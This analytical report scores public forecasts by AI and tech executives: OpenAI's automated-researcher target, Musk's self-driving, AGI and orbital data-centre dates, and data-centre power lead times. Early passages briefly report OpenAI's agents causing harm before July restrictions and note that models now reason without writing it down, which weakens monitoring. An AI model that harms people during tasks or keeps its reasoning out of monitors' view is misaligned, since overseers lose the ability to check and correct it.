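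These percentages reveal something that OpenAI didn't state directly. If A is Astra's share before the restriction and B is everyone else's, then:

0.172 × B = 0.85 × 0.592 × A, so B ≈ 2.9 × A

Astra therefore had about a quarter of the capacity in the training workloads OpenAI analysed. The restriction severely slowed one line of research, but total compute use fell by only about 2%. OpenAI drew much the same lesson, that chips barred from one use will be put to another. Slowing AI development as a whole would require restricting the other uses as well.

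OpenAI changed its training plan over the summer for reasons unrelated to whether a forecast was right. On 19 July, it intended to keep training its newest models. Two days later it had stopped, although the models were no less promising. It held Astra back because the model seemed more capable than OpenAI could safely handle. An observer who saw only the drop in training might have concluded that the research was going badly.

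OpenAI was reacting to events, though, and the July restrictions came after its agents had done harm. It also kept the March 2028 date. The clearest sign of a lasting change is that staff contributions to safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September, which OpenAI attributes partly to new hires and partly to the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident.

The plan might change again. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published on the same day as the verdict on the intern, Pachocki (2026) promised that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". He wrote that no laboratory had solved monitoring and alignment (getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards) well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He also expected doubts about monitoring to hold back general AI progress more and more. Monitoring is difficult partly because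 OpenAI watches its models by reading the reasoning they write down, and they can now do more without writing any.

But Pachocki also gives strong reasons to keep going. He believes that automating research is the only way for OpenAI to stay at the frontier. He also argues that the world needs powerful AI to defend it against other AI, an argument Kahn calls circular. He adds that OpenAI could have made its models better at mathematics but prioritized automated research because it seemed more urgent. OpenAI will therefore be reluctant to let the second date slip.

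### What would count as success in March 2028

OpenAI has described the automated researcher in several ways. The earliest description in the table comes from TechCrunch's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*, the second from The Decoder's account of Pachocki's March interview, the third from Altman and Pachocki in OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit*, and the last from the September post.

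| Date of statement | What OpenAI would have by March 2028 |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | A system "capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects" |
| March 2026 | A system of many agents that can tackle complex problems independently |
| June 2026 | Perhaps "a significant fraction of our research" done by AI, in tandem with OpenAI's researchers |
| September 2026 | An AI researcher that works "under human supervision" on deep learning and alignment |

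The first two descriptions are of an AI that works on its own, while in the last two, people work alongside it or supervise it. There is a good reason for the change. Pachocki writes that the hard part of automating research is doing it in a way that "keeps people a part of the continued improvement process". On this view, an AI researcher that needed no people would also be a failure. But the later wording is also much easier to meet. If a quarter counts as a significant fraction, Anthropic met the June version of the goal in August 2026, according to its own index, nineteen months before OpenAI's date.

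The September announcement would be a poor model for the next one. A better test would keep human supervision and still measure autonomy, by allowing people to set the question and stop the work but not to fix it. It could run as follows:

1. An outside evaluator draws 50 projects at random from those OpenAI's researchers are about to start, each of which would take a skilled researcher at least a month.
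2. The system gets the question, a compute budget and the access that an employee would have. It designs the experiments, runs them and decides when to change direction.
3. Researchers who don't know whether a person or an AI did the work judge the results, alongside human projects of similar length.
4. OpenAI succeeds if the system's results are at least as good as the typical human result in half of the projects, by 31 March 2028.

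The thresholds are debatable, and others would work as well if OpenAI announced them early. The random draw matters most, because it prevents researchers from giving the system only the work it is good at. Choosing projects of a month or more also distinguishes the researcher from the intern.

On the November figures, that would be a long way off. By the same curve, OpenAI's agents could complete tasks of about 50 minutes unaided half the time in March, and tasks of 2.2 hours in October, so the length doubled every five months. At that pace, it would reach about 23 hours in March 2028, the few days' work that OpenAI expected of the intern. To reach a working month of 167 hours by then, the length would have to double almost twice as fast. Pachocki has a "strong expectation" that recent progress could be sustained into recursive self-improvement, and if agents do speed up the research that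 improves them, a constant doubling time will be too pessimistic.

OpenAI might also miss the date on purpose. It can already document a slowdown, because its August figures list the capacity it withheld from Astra separately from the capacity it used elsewhere. If it published such figures every quarter, outsiders could tell in March 2028 whether it had failed to build an automated researcher or had decided to wait.

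## Musk's dates for AI, self-driving cars and data centres

No AI executive has given the public more dates than Elon Musk. He has forecast self-driving Teslas almost every year since the mid-2010s, and more recently has given dates for AI smarter than any human and for data centres in orbit. Because the same person made all these forecasts, any large differences in their accuracy are probably due more to the subject than to his character.

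Musk rarely states a probability, so most of his forecasts have no Brier score. But he often forecasts the same event again, which allows a simpler measure, the slip:

slip = months the due date moved ÷ years between the two forecasts

A forecaster who keeps to the same date has a slip of 0, while one who says "next year" every year has a slip of 12, because the event always stays a year away. A low slip doesn't make a date right. Legg's date for AGI, for example, has hardly moved since 2011 but could still be wrong.

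### Ten forecasts of a car that drives itself

Musk's record on self-driving cars is the longest, and he missed all ten of the dates below.

| Date of statement | What Musk expected | Due |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | A car capable of full autonomy in about three years | October 2018 |
| December 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | December 2017 |
| June 2016 | Complete autonomy in less than two years | June 2018 |
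| May 2017 | Drivers able to sleep at the wheel in about two years | May 2019 |
| November 2018 | Full self-driving next year | December 2019 |
| July 2020 | The basic functions of full autonomy this year | December 2020 |
| January 2021 | A car that drives itself more reliably than a person this year | December 2021 |
| April 2022 | Driving software at least as capable as people this year | December 2022 |
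| July 2023 | Full self-driving later this year | December 2023 |
| April 2025 | People able to sleep in their cars in many US cities this year | December 2025 |

Between December 2015 and April 2025, the due date slipped by 96 months, or 10.3 months a year. The rate depends somewhat on which forecasts are used, and a straight line fitted through all ten gives 9.3 months a year.

The average does not show that the trend changed in about 2020. Until then, the predicted wait was getting shorter, from 24 months in December 2015 to 5 in July 2020. If that trend had continued, the wait would have reached zero in the autumn of 2021. Instead, the predicted date moved about a year later every year until 2025. A shrinking wait may therefore mean only that the forecaster has less room left to shorten it, and not that the event is near.

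Musk was at his most confident in February 2019, when he said that by the end of that year a Tesla would be able to find its owner in a car park and drive to the destination without any help, and that this was "not a question mark". If that means a 99% probability, the forecast's Brier score is 0.98, close to the worst possible score of 1. In April 2019 he forecast that by the end of 2020 there would be more than a million Tesla robotaxis, which are cars that carry paying passengers without a driver.

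Tesla's robotaxi service opened in Austin, Texas, on 22 June 2025, with an employee in each car who could stop it. By November 2026 it ran without employees in the cars in eight cities in Texas and Florida, but still used human supervisors in the San Francisco Bay Area. The cars had driven about 3.3 million miles unsupervised by October. The system sold to private owners still required the driver to watch the road. Unsupervised driving therefore arrived more than eight years after the end of 2017, when Musk had expected it, and only in certain places. He had also forecast a million robotaxis for 2020.

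In January 2026, Musk also said he expected fully autonomous Teslas in a quarter to a half of the United States by the end of the year, including "dozens of major cities", if regulators approved. "Dozens" means at least 24, so the service would have to triple the number of cities it covers in a few weeks. Texas and Florida together have about a sixth of the US population, so even counting everyone in both states falls short of a quarter.

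Musk's forecasts have been more accurate over short periods. In June 2025 he tentatively gave 22 June as the launch date for Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin, and said a car would drive itself from the factory to a customer on 28 June. Both happened on time. In January 2026 he expected Tesla to start making the Cybercab, a taxi with no steering wheel or pedals, in April, and it did, though production was very slow. He made these forecasts days or months ahead, about events that Tesla largely scheduled itself. Tesla could also meet a date by launching something less ambitious, as it did in Austin. Musk had said in January 2025 that the service there would be unsupervised when it opened in June.

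### AI smarter than any human

In March 2024, Musk wrote that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year" and smarter than all humans combined by 2029, according to *Elon Musk* (2024), an article on the news site Inquirer.net. He repeated the forecast on 8 April in an interview with Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund. His guess was "around the end of next year", or December 2025, which *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) describes as a faster timetable than his earlier ones. When Tangen asked about AGI, Musk defined it as AI "smarter than the smartest human" and answered "probably next year, within two years" (HeraldLIVE, 2024), which moves the latest date to April 2026.

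Both dates have passed. "Smarter" is open to interpretation, but Musk's own remarks count against his forecast. On 14 September 2026, someone on X asked him how close Grok 4.8, then xAI's next model, was to AGI. He replied that AGI would be Grok 5, according to IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026). His reply implies that AGI, as he defined it in 2024, had not yet arrived.

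On 10 November, Musk said Grok 5 could overtake Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months. If Grok 5 is also the AGI he meant in September, his date for AGI has moved from December 2025 to about February 2027. It has slipped 13 months in 2.6 years, or about 5 months a year, which is half the rate for his self-driving car forecasts. This comparison favours the AI forecast, because the new date hasn't arrived yet. If Musk says in February 2027 that AGI will come by the end of that year, the slip will rise to more than 8 months a year.

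The Irish Times (2024) reported that Musk's date held only if the supply of electricity and hardware kept up with demand. This condition was reasonable, since a shortage of advanced chips was then delaying the training of Grok 2. But his own company soon obtained a great deal of both. SpaceX reports that the rated power draw of its AI computers rose from roughly nothing at the end of 2023 to 0.3 GW a year later and 0.8 GW at the end of 2025. By mid-2026 it had enough computing capacity to rent some to Anthropic. A shortage may have slowed the wider industry, but it is hard to blame a shortage for xAI's failure to build such an AI.

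His date for AI smarter than all humans combined has not yet passed. In April 2024 he again said it would arrive within five years, or by April 2029. In 2023 he said superintelligence was five or six years away, which also means 2028 or 2029. The date has not slipped, but he made all three statements within about a year.

### Grok 5 against Claude Opus 5.5

The forecast about Opus 5.5 has a much nearer deadline, between 10 January and 10 February 2027. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) reports that Musk made the forecast while conceding that Grok 4.8, which xAI had not yet released, would not be as good as the Anthropic model.

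xAI had been releasing models quickly. Grok 4.5 came out on 8 July, according to 钛媒体's *Grok 4.5和Claude 4.8，在我电脑里“打”起来了*, and Grok 4.6 was available by 20 August. Then the pace slowed. In mid-September, Musk said Grok 4.8 would finish training that week. Eight weeks later it had only just entered reinforcement learning, as EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reported. He may have meant only pretraining in September, in which case he could have been right, but few readers would have understood "finish training" that way.

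Musk attributed part of the delay to a rewrite of the company's software for reinforcement learning and for running models. The rewrite only has to be done once, and faster software could speed up the next model. SpaceX was also already training Grok 5 in June. Still, xAI seems more likely than not to miss the date, because it has to finish Grok 4.8, and perhaps Grok 4.9, which Musk had also promised, while preparing a larger advance.

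Musk didn't say how to measure the result. 24/7 Wall St. (2026), in *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5*, reports that both models scored 59 on an index of how well models use tools and complete multi-step tasks. Less than a month later, Musk said the newer Grok 4.7 was roughly equal to Opus 5, so he apparently didn't think Grok 4.6 had fully caught up. By that standard, winning on one index wouldn't be enough for Grok 5. A fair test would require xAI to release Grok 5 by 10 February and would use a broad set of benchmarks chosen before the release.

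Overtaking Opus 5.5 would not necessarily make Grok the best model either, because rivals keep releasing new ones. *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Musk himself called Anthropic the leader in AI and expected it to have a successor to its Mythos model soon.

That remark retracted an earlier forecast. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *'I was clearly wrong'* (2026), Musk had written in September 2025 that "winning was never in the set of possible outcomes for Anthropic". Taken literally, that is a probability of 0%, which gets the worst possible Brier score, 1, if the event happens. Nobody has defined "winning", and a lead in July isn't a final victory, but Musk said he was "clearly wrong". By then Anthropic was also a large customer of his, which made the admission easier.

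### How fast SpaceX built Colossus

Musk's strongest record is in building data centres. xAI, which SpaceX now owns, put the first cluster of computers at its Colossus site into service in 122 days, and the first at Colossus 2 in 91. SpaceX gives the industry benchmark for a new 100-megawatt data centre as about two years, which is roughly six times as long as the first cluster took at Colossus and eight times as long as at Colossus 2.

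The comparison somewhat favours Colossus, because the benchmark is for a new building on an empty site, while the first Colossus went into an old factory. A first cluster is also only part of a data centre. According to Epoch AI, Colossus reached the computing power of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips on 2 September 2024 and of 200,000 on 17 February 2025. Doubling its computing power therefore took 168 days, longer than opening the site. But if 200,000 chips correspond to the 0.3 gigawatts that SpaceX reported for the end of 2024, the first half drew about 150 megawatts, more than the benchmark site.

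SpaceX's claims about size are also mostly accurate. In June 2026 it said that Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 together provided about 1.0 GW, and that it was the first company to deploy a "gigawatt-scale AI training cluster". If Colossus 1 still drew 0.3 GW, Colossus 2 had only about 0.7 GW. Colossus 2 would have reached a gigawatt only if SpaceX also counted cooling and other equipment, which Epoch AI assumes adds as much as 40% at such a site.

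Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) uses satellite images, permits and company disclosures to estimate the IT power of Colossus 2, the capacity of its computers alone, at about 946 megawatts. That made it the largest operating AI data centre in September, but by November the New Carlisle site that Amazon built for Anthropic had passed it with 1,037 megawatts. The order is uncertain, because the two sites differ by only 10% and about one in five of these estimates is wrong by more than a factor of 1.4. Colossus 2 still had the most computing capacity of any AI data centre in the world in November, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026). So SpaceX's claim to a gigawatt was, at worst, a few months early.

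The 122-day and 91-day figures don't show that Musk forecast the construction well, because SpaceX published them after the work was done. Even a very fast build can miss an earlier target date. Scoring his forecasts would require dates he gave before the work began. Epoch AI projects that Colossus 2 will reach 1,531 megawatts in 2027, so a public date from Musk for that expansion would be easy to check.

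### Data centres in orbit

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Musk said that space would be the cheapest place to put AI within two to three years (January 2028 to January 2029), and called the idea "a no-brainer". Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) compared this with a draft of SpaceX's prospectus, in which the company warned that the technology was unproven and might never make commercial sense.

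There is a serious argument for the idea. A satellite in the right orbit gets almost constant sunlight, and SpaceX says a solar panel there can produce more than five times as much energy as one of the same area on the ground. The satellite also needs no grid connection, which helps because US electricity generation has been growing by less than 3% a year. SpaceX already operates about 9,600 communications satellites, so it knows how to build them in bulk and keep them from colliding.

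Musk's forecast, however, was about cost, and its date is very hard to reconcile with SpaceX's plans. The company expects to start deploying AI satellites "as early as 2028". For the forecast to come true by the later end of Musk's window, satellites would have to become cheaper than every alternative on Earth within about a year of the first launch. In its prospectus, SpaceX says only that orbital data centres can "eventually" cost less.

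SpaceX assumes its satellites will carry at least 100 kilowatts of computing power per metric ton. At that ratio, the computers of Colossus 2 would weigh this much in orbit:

946 MW ÷ 0.1 MW per ton = 9,460 tons

SpaceX had launched about 7,400 tons in total by March 2026. Its new rocket, Starship, is designed to carry 100 tons per flight, so launching the equivalent of one existing data centre would take about 95 flights. The company's long-term goal of adding 100 GW a year would mean launching a million tons a year, around 450 times what it launched in 2025.

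Starship had made twelve test flights by June 2026 but had not begun delivering payloads to orbit. SpaceX says that AI satellites need the rocket to be fully reusable before they are "economically compelling" at scale. Its other warnings are unusually direct:

- Nobody has ever operated AI computers of this kind in orbit, and ground tests can't fully reproduce the conditions.
- Engineers could not easily repair or upgrade the hardware, so a failed part might mean a permanent loss of capacity.
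- The plan might require approval for as many as a million satellites.
- It would also need far more AI chips than SpaceX can currently get, and the chip factory it hopes to build with Tesla and Intel may not succeed.

The Next Web adds that chips become outdated every two to three years. Technicians can swap them on Earth, but in orbit each replacement needs a launch or a robot. SpaceX expects to replace whole satellites regularly anyway, which weakens this objection. Radiation is a bigger problem, since it can corrupt calculations and permanently damage circuits. One remedy is to run every calculation on three processors and take the majority answer, but that triples the hardware and would cancel much of the saving on energy.

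### Why Musk builds faster than he invents

Musk's forecasts went wrong most often when the work depended on something nobody had yet invented. Tesla, for example, couldn't buy a working self-driving system from anyone. The first Colossus site, by contrast, used an existing building and chips that xAI could order from suppliers. SpaceX relies heavily on gas turbines for power, so it did not have to wait for the grid to supply everything. It could also pay to build faster. Its AI division spent $7.7 billion on equipment and construction in the first quarter of 2026, more than nine times the division's revenue.

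Musk's hardware projects can also run late, so the difference isn't simply between hardware and software. In August 2022, he said he was trying to get Starship into orbit by the end of that year. Nearly four years later, SpaceX expected the rocket to start delivering payloads in the second half of 2026.

| Subject | Earlier statement | Later statement | Slip, months per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starship reaching orbit, then delivering payloads | August 2022, for December 2022 | June 2026, for December 2026 at the latest | About 12 |
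| Cars that drive themselves | December 2015, for December 2017 | April 2025, for December 2025 | 10 |
| AI smarter than any human | April 2024, for December 2025 | November 2026, for February 2027 | 5 so far |

The Starship figure is a rough upper limit, because delivering payloads is harder than reaching orbit and the 2022 date was a goal. But Starship is hardware that Musk's own company designs and builds, and its schedule slipped about as badly as that of Tesla's self-driving software. Both needed engineering that had never worked before.

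Musk's dates also depend on outside approval, though this explains less of the delay than his conditions suggest. Starship needs a waiver from US aviation rules to fly back over land to its launch site, and SpaceX needs regulators to keep permitting gas turbines. In June 2016, Musk allowed one extra year for regulation after the self-driving technology was finished, but the technology itself took almost another decade.

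In October 2024, Musk forecast unsupervised driving in Texas and California for the following year, while admitting, "I tend to be a little optimistic with time frames." He could have corrected for this bias by giving a later date. He didn't, which suggests that at least some of his dates are goals rather than forecasts.

A common defence of such goals is that they make staff work faster. A team that would take twelve months with a comfortable deadline might take nine with a deadline of six, missing the deadline by three months but still finishing three months sooner. This may well be part of how SpaceX built Colossus so quickly.

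The idea that ambitious deadlines make staff work faster is a poor defence of Musk's other forecasts. In 2024, he predicted what AI in general would do, including AI built by people who don't work for him. His dates for self-driving also reached customers and investors deciding whether to buy cars or shares, and neither group can make the engineers work faster. Even his staff have less reason to believe a deadline after he has missed ten.

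Investors sued over the self-driving dates in 2023. Tesla's lawyers argued that Musk's statements were "corporate puffery", meaning vague optimism. A judge accepted this and dismissed the case in September 2024, though the investors were free to try again. But a forecast of "this year" is specific. Musk could keep the ambitious deadline for his engineers and give the public a second date that he would bet on.

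## How long data centres and power take, and what executives say about it

Musk built Colossus quickly by using an existing building and gas turbines. A company that starts with an empty field and wants a gigawatt from the US grid will usually wait about four years. So it has to decide how much capacity it needs long before it knows what its models will be able to do.

### From decision to operation

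A developer generally needs federal, state and local permits before construction can start. Anthropic's policy paper *Build AI in America* (2025) lists land-use and environmental permits at all three levels, and local zoning alone can take years. Anthropic expected construction of a gigawatt site to take up to two years. The trade magazine Electrical Contractor gives 18 to 24 months for the shell of a data centre in most US markets.

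Developers can go ahead with construction while they wait for a grid connection, which is usually the longest wait. The same magazine cites a national average of four years from the property company JLL, up from 12 to 18 months in 2022. That includes the utility's studies, its equipment orders, and the building of lines and substations. A site that needs a new long-distance power line could wait far longer, since Anthropic says those lines take more than ten years on average.

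A developer can try to avoid the queue by generating its own power, but the equipment is scarce. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter summary of work by the International Energy Agency (IEA), gives lead times of two to three years for transformers, five years for gas turbines and one to two years for the high-end memory that AI chips need. *Power Is the First AI Policy*, from NYU DRI, a research institute at New York University, gives four to five years for transformers. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated a shorter wait for chips, about six months for a company buying tens of thousands of them.

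| Step | Typical time in the US | When it can start |
|---|---|---|
| Permits | Months to several years | Once the company has a site |
| Grid connection | About four years | Alongside the permits |
| Transformers | Two to five years | When the buyer is willing to risk an order |
| Gas turbines, for on-site power | About five years | When the buyer is willing to risk an order |
| Building | 18 to 24 months | After the permits |
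| Chips | About six months, longer if memory is short | During construction |

Much of this work can happen at the same time, so the waits don't simply add up. For a site that depends on the grid, a simple version is:

time to full power = the longer of (permits + building) and (grid connection)

Suppose the permits take one year, construction takes two, and the grid connection, which starts at the same time as the permits, takes four. The building is finished after three years but lacks full power for another year. Halving the construction time wouldn't make the data centre open any sooner.

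Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build gigawatt-scale data centres in two years or less, counting from when satellite images or permits show that work on the land has begun. By then, the developer may already have spent years waiting for a connection, which may explain why this estimate is shorter than the four-year figure. It may also be why Amodei puts the lead time at only a year or two.

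AI models change much faster than this. Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5 in about a year. A company that requests a grid connection in December 2026 and waits four years will get its power in December 2030. If task horizons double every seven months until then, AI will complete tasks about 120 times as long as it does now, or about 4,000 times as long if they double every four months. Demand would probably be very different in those two cases, but the company has to choose the size of the site today.

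The wait also grows with the size of the investment. A laboratory can rent up to about $30 million of computing capacity almost immediately, but at around $300 billion it may need new chip factories, which take four to five years to build. Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. It calculated that OpenAI's compute would be worth a trillion dollars by about 2030 if past growth continued, but that longer lead times would delay this until about 2035.

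### What executives have said about power

In January 2024, at a Bloomberg event in Davos, Altman said of energy production, "There's no way to get there without a breakthrough," and added that this was a reason to invest more in fusion. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Quote of the day by OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* presented the remark as a "reality check on the path to superintelligent AI". Someone who read only the headline could have thought that Altman doubted his company's methods.

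Altman gave no date or quantity, so his remark can't be scored. AI now uses tens of gigawatts, none of it from fusion. He could still be right about some much higher level of demand, but the companies have reached today's level with gas turbines and ordinary grid power.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast in October 2025 that he might have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", and that this was already his problem, according to Tom's Hardware. He lacked finished buildings close to power. His statement is stronger evidence than a forecast, because he was describing his own company and the admission did not flatter it.

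Nadella was responding to a question about Jensen Huang, who had said there was no chance of a compute glut in the next two to three years. That period ends between late 2027 and late 2028. Huang sells the chips, so he has an obvious reason to say this. But Nadella's unused chips don't prove Huang wrong, because a company can have surplus chips in a warehouse and still be short of working compute.

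The complaints continued in 2026. In August, Marsden Hanna, Google's head of sustainability and energy policy, said the first question about a new data centre was whether power was available (Daneman, 2026, *Data Center Demand Booming, but Supply Is Facing Constraints*). In October, Goldman Sachs warned that the US grid was becoming AI's biggest bottleneck (Mills, 2026, *Power is probably the forever bottleneck*). In a sponsored article in The Information, Charles Fisher, the chief financial officer of the cloud company Lambda, described a "choreography problem" in which customers' demand arrives much faster than anyone can finish a building.

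Anthropic's forecasts in its 2025 paper are easier to check. The company expected to use a 2 GW data centre for a single training run in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028, if the United States removed the obstacles to building them. In November 2026, the largest operating site had about 1.04 GW of computers. Epoch AI finds that the largest site's capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, it would pass 2 GW in about September 2027 and 5 GW in about October 2028, so Anthropic's dates fit the trend. But Anthropic was arguing for faster permits in the paper, which gave it a reason to choose high figures.

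### Amodei's 300 gigawatts

In his February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei estimated that the whole industry was building 10 to 15 GW of compute that year and that this figure was roughly tripling annually. He projected 30 to 40 GW in 2027, perhaps 100 GW in 2028 and perhaps 300 GW in 2029. He warned that he was doing the math in his head, and he gave no probability.

Amodei's starting figure is reasonable and may be low. Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 GW. It multiplies the chips' rated power by 2.5 to account for servers, networking, cooling and other equipment, so the chips alone would need about 12 GW. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Growth of 50% from 30 GW would add 15 GW, the upper end of his range for 2026.

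The growth rate is much more doubtful. Later in the interview, Amodei said that "the compute is growing 3x a year". Newer chips do more calculations per watt, so computing power can triple without tripling the electricity it needs. Hardware efficiency improves by roughly 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*:

growth in gigawatts = growth in computing power ÷ growth in efficiency = 3 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 2.1

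Data on the largest sites support this adjustment. The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, or grown about 3.3-fold a year, while the record for power has grown 2.3-fold a year. The first rate is 1.43 times the second, which is close to the 40% efficiency gain. Amodei seems to have taken a growth rate that is about right for computing capacity and applied it to gigawatts.

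Even threefold growth in computing power may be too high for the industry as a whole. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Dividing this by 1.4 gives growth of about 1.8-fold a year in gigawatts. Both adjusted projections in the table start at 12.5 GW, the middle of Amodei's range.

| Year | Amodei's additions | If computing power grows 3-fold a year | If it grows 2.5-fold a year |
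|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10–15 GW | 12.5 GW | 12.5 GW |
| 2027 | 30–40 GW | 27 GW | 22 GW |
| 2028 | 100 GW | 57 GW | 40 GW |
| 2029 | 300 GW | 123 GW | 71 GW |

The last column gives less than a quarter of Amodei's figure for 2029. Even if the industry added 30 GW in 2026, doubling what existed a year earlier, the same growth rate would give only about 170 GW in 2029.

Amodei's words, "the amount of compute the industry is building this year", suggest that he meant the amount added each year, but he may have meant the total in operation. His 100 GW for 2028 would then match Anthropic's paper, in which the company expected the United States to need at least 50 GW for AI that year and put the country's share of the world's data-centre power use at almost half. But the total for 2026 would be 10 to 15 GW, less than half of what Epoch AI estimates the chips sold by the end of 2025 already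 needed.

On that reading, the world would have around 480 GW of AI capacity by the end of 2029. Most published forecasts are far lower. RAND projected 117 GW for AI worldwide by 2028, according to Anthropic's paper. Amodei's figures imply almost 180 GW by then. The consultancy McKinsey projected 156 GW for data centres by 2030, according to the sponsored article in The Information.

The IEA expects all the world's data centres, including those that don't run AI, to use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, an average of 108 GW. A site's average use is lower than its capacity, so this figure can't be compared directly with forecasts of capacity. But even if data centres ran at half their capacity on average, the IEA's figure would imply a total capacity of about 217 GW, less than Amodei expected the industry to add in 2029 alone.

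Building 300 GW in a year is physically possible. China connected more than 400 GW of new generation to its grid in 2024, according to Anthropic, while the United States connected several dozen. Forecasters have also underestimated AI's power needs before. A leading 2023 forecast put AI's worldwide needs in 2028 at 14 to 19 GW, but Epoch AI estimates that they had already passed that range by the end of 2025. In August 2025, Epoch AI and the research institute EPRI forecast that US AI capacity could reach more than 50 GW by 2030, according to Modern Power Systems. Less than a year later, Epoch AI's guide *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gave a figure of 100 GW if the trend continued.

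Amodei used his projection to argue that the industry would be spending "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029". That could be roughly right, at least for 2029, even if his power projection for that year is wrong by a factor of four. Adding the two slower projections to the 30 GW that existed at the end of 2025 gives totals of about 175 and 250 GW by the end of 2029. Running that much capacity would cost between $1.8 trillion and $3.7 trillion a year at his price of $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt per year.

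### Grid requests that nobody intends to use

Utilities try to forecast demand from customers' connection requests, but many of those requests aren't real. Hanna said that some developers submit several identical requests to see which gets approved first. Severin Borenstein, an energy economist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the same conference that the total projected demand is "not a real number", because data-centre companies don't intend to build everything they have asked for.

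Duplicate and speculative requests can greatly inflate apparent demand. Suppose developers have requested 600 GW, each project appears in three queues, and half of the projects will never find the money or customers they need. The real demand is then 600 ÷ 3 ÷ 2, or 100 GW. A utility that sees only its own queue can't easily correct for this, because the duplicates may be in another state.

Developers of real projects also often request larger grid connections than they need at first, then fill the data centres with servers gradually, according to the IEA. Utilities have started asking developers for more money up front so that they aren't left paying for unused equipment, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*. This should discourage duplicate requests, because holding a place in three queues would cost three times as much.

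Bad forecasts can raise electricity prices before new data centres are built. Wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. An independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of that increase to data centres. Ostrovsky reports that some observers blame the grid operator's forecasts more than any actual growth in use. Texas also has many new data centres but relies less on forecasts to set prices, and its prices rose much less.

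### How often large projects finish late

In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, and Dan Gardner report that only 8.5% of more than 16,000 projects met both their budget and their schedule. Some of the rest were over budget but on time, so fewer than 91.5% finished late. Solar farms had some of the smallest cost overruns, partly because builders assemble them from many identical parts. Data centres might share some of that advantage, since companies build them in phases and repeat the same design.

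The evidence on data centres themselves is less encouraging. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh told Osmonbekov that she expects 50% to 60% of US projects to miss the one-to-two-year schedules their developers hope for. NYU DRI reports that nearly half of the 12 GW of US capacity planned for 2026 was already facing delays or cancellation.

The risk of delay is greater for plans that involve several sites. If each of five sites has a 45% chance of opening on time and the delays are independent, the chance that all five open on time is less than 2% (0.45⁵). Delays often share a cause, such as a shortage of transformers, so the sites are more likely to be all on time or all late than if the delays were independent. An executive who gives one date for the whole plan should still allow for the slowest site.

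Estimates can also be too pessimistic. In 2025, Epoch AI wrote that Meta's Hyperion data centre, with more than 1.5 GW, was expected in late 2029 or 2030. Later that year, after studying the site's construction and permits, Epoch AI expected the first phase to open in January 2028. A first phase can train and run models before the whole site is finished.

### Gas, batteries and flexible demand

Many companies now generate their own power from natural gas. The cost of fuel does little to deter them, because electricity is a small part of what a data centre costs. A gigawatt used continuously for a year is 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, or about $1.3 billion at 15 cents each. That is roughly a tenth of Amodei's figure for the cost of a gigawatt of compute. Paying twice as much for power would therefore raise the total by only about a tenth, and opening a year earlier may be well worth the extra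 cost.

Getting the turbines is the harder problem, because a new one takes about five years to arrive. The IEA calculates that a site relying on its own gas plant needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand, to cover breakdowns and sudden changes in load. Developers have proposed 70 GW of on-site power, but only 5.6 GW was under construction, according to *The IEA Weighs in*. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas to power data centres by 2030, and doubts that building it is reliably faster than waiting for the grid.

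Local opposition can slow gas projects too. Nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory disease, spiked in Memphis neighbourhoods near the first Colossus site after its turbines arrived.

Batteries can smooth out the load of an AI data centre, which can swing by more than half of its rated capacity within a second. The IEA thinks data centres could install 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030. But most batteries run down within hours, so they can't replace a power plant.

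Flexible demand might free up the most power. Grids have spare capacity for most of the year and run short only at peak times. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated that the US grid could supply another 76 GW if the new users cut back for 0.25% of the year, as Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, explains. That is equivalent to about 22 hours of full shutdown. At Amodei's prices, a 1 GW site would lose $25 million to $38 million of compute a year, far less than the cost of waiting several more years for a connection.

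Norris's estimate shows how much generation is available, but a particular site may still lack the power lines to use it. Interrupting a large training run is also awkward. Ostrovsky observes that if data centres could easily cut their power use, they would already be doing it. They also have little incentive to do so. *Power Access for AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that markets can reward power producers for cutting output when there is too much electricity, but have no comparable system to reward large users for using less when there is too little. Some utilities now offer provisional connections, which let a data centre start earlier if it accepts interruptions when the grid is under strain.

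### Whether power has slowed AI so far

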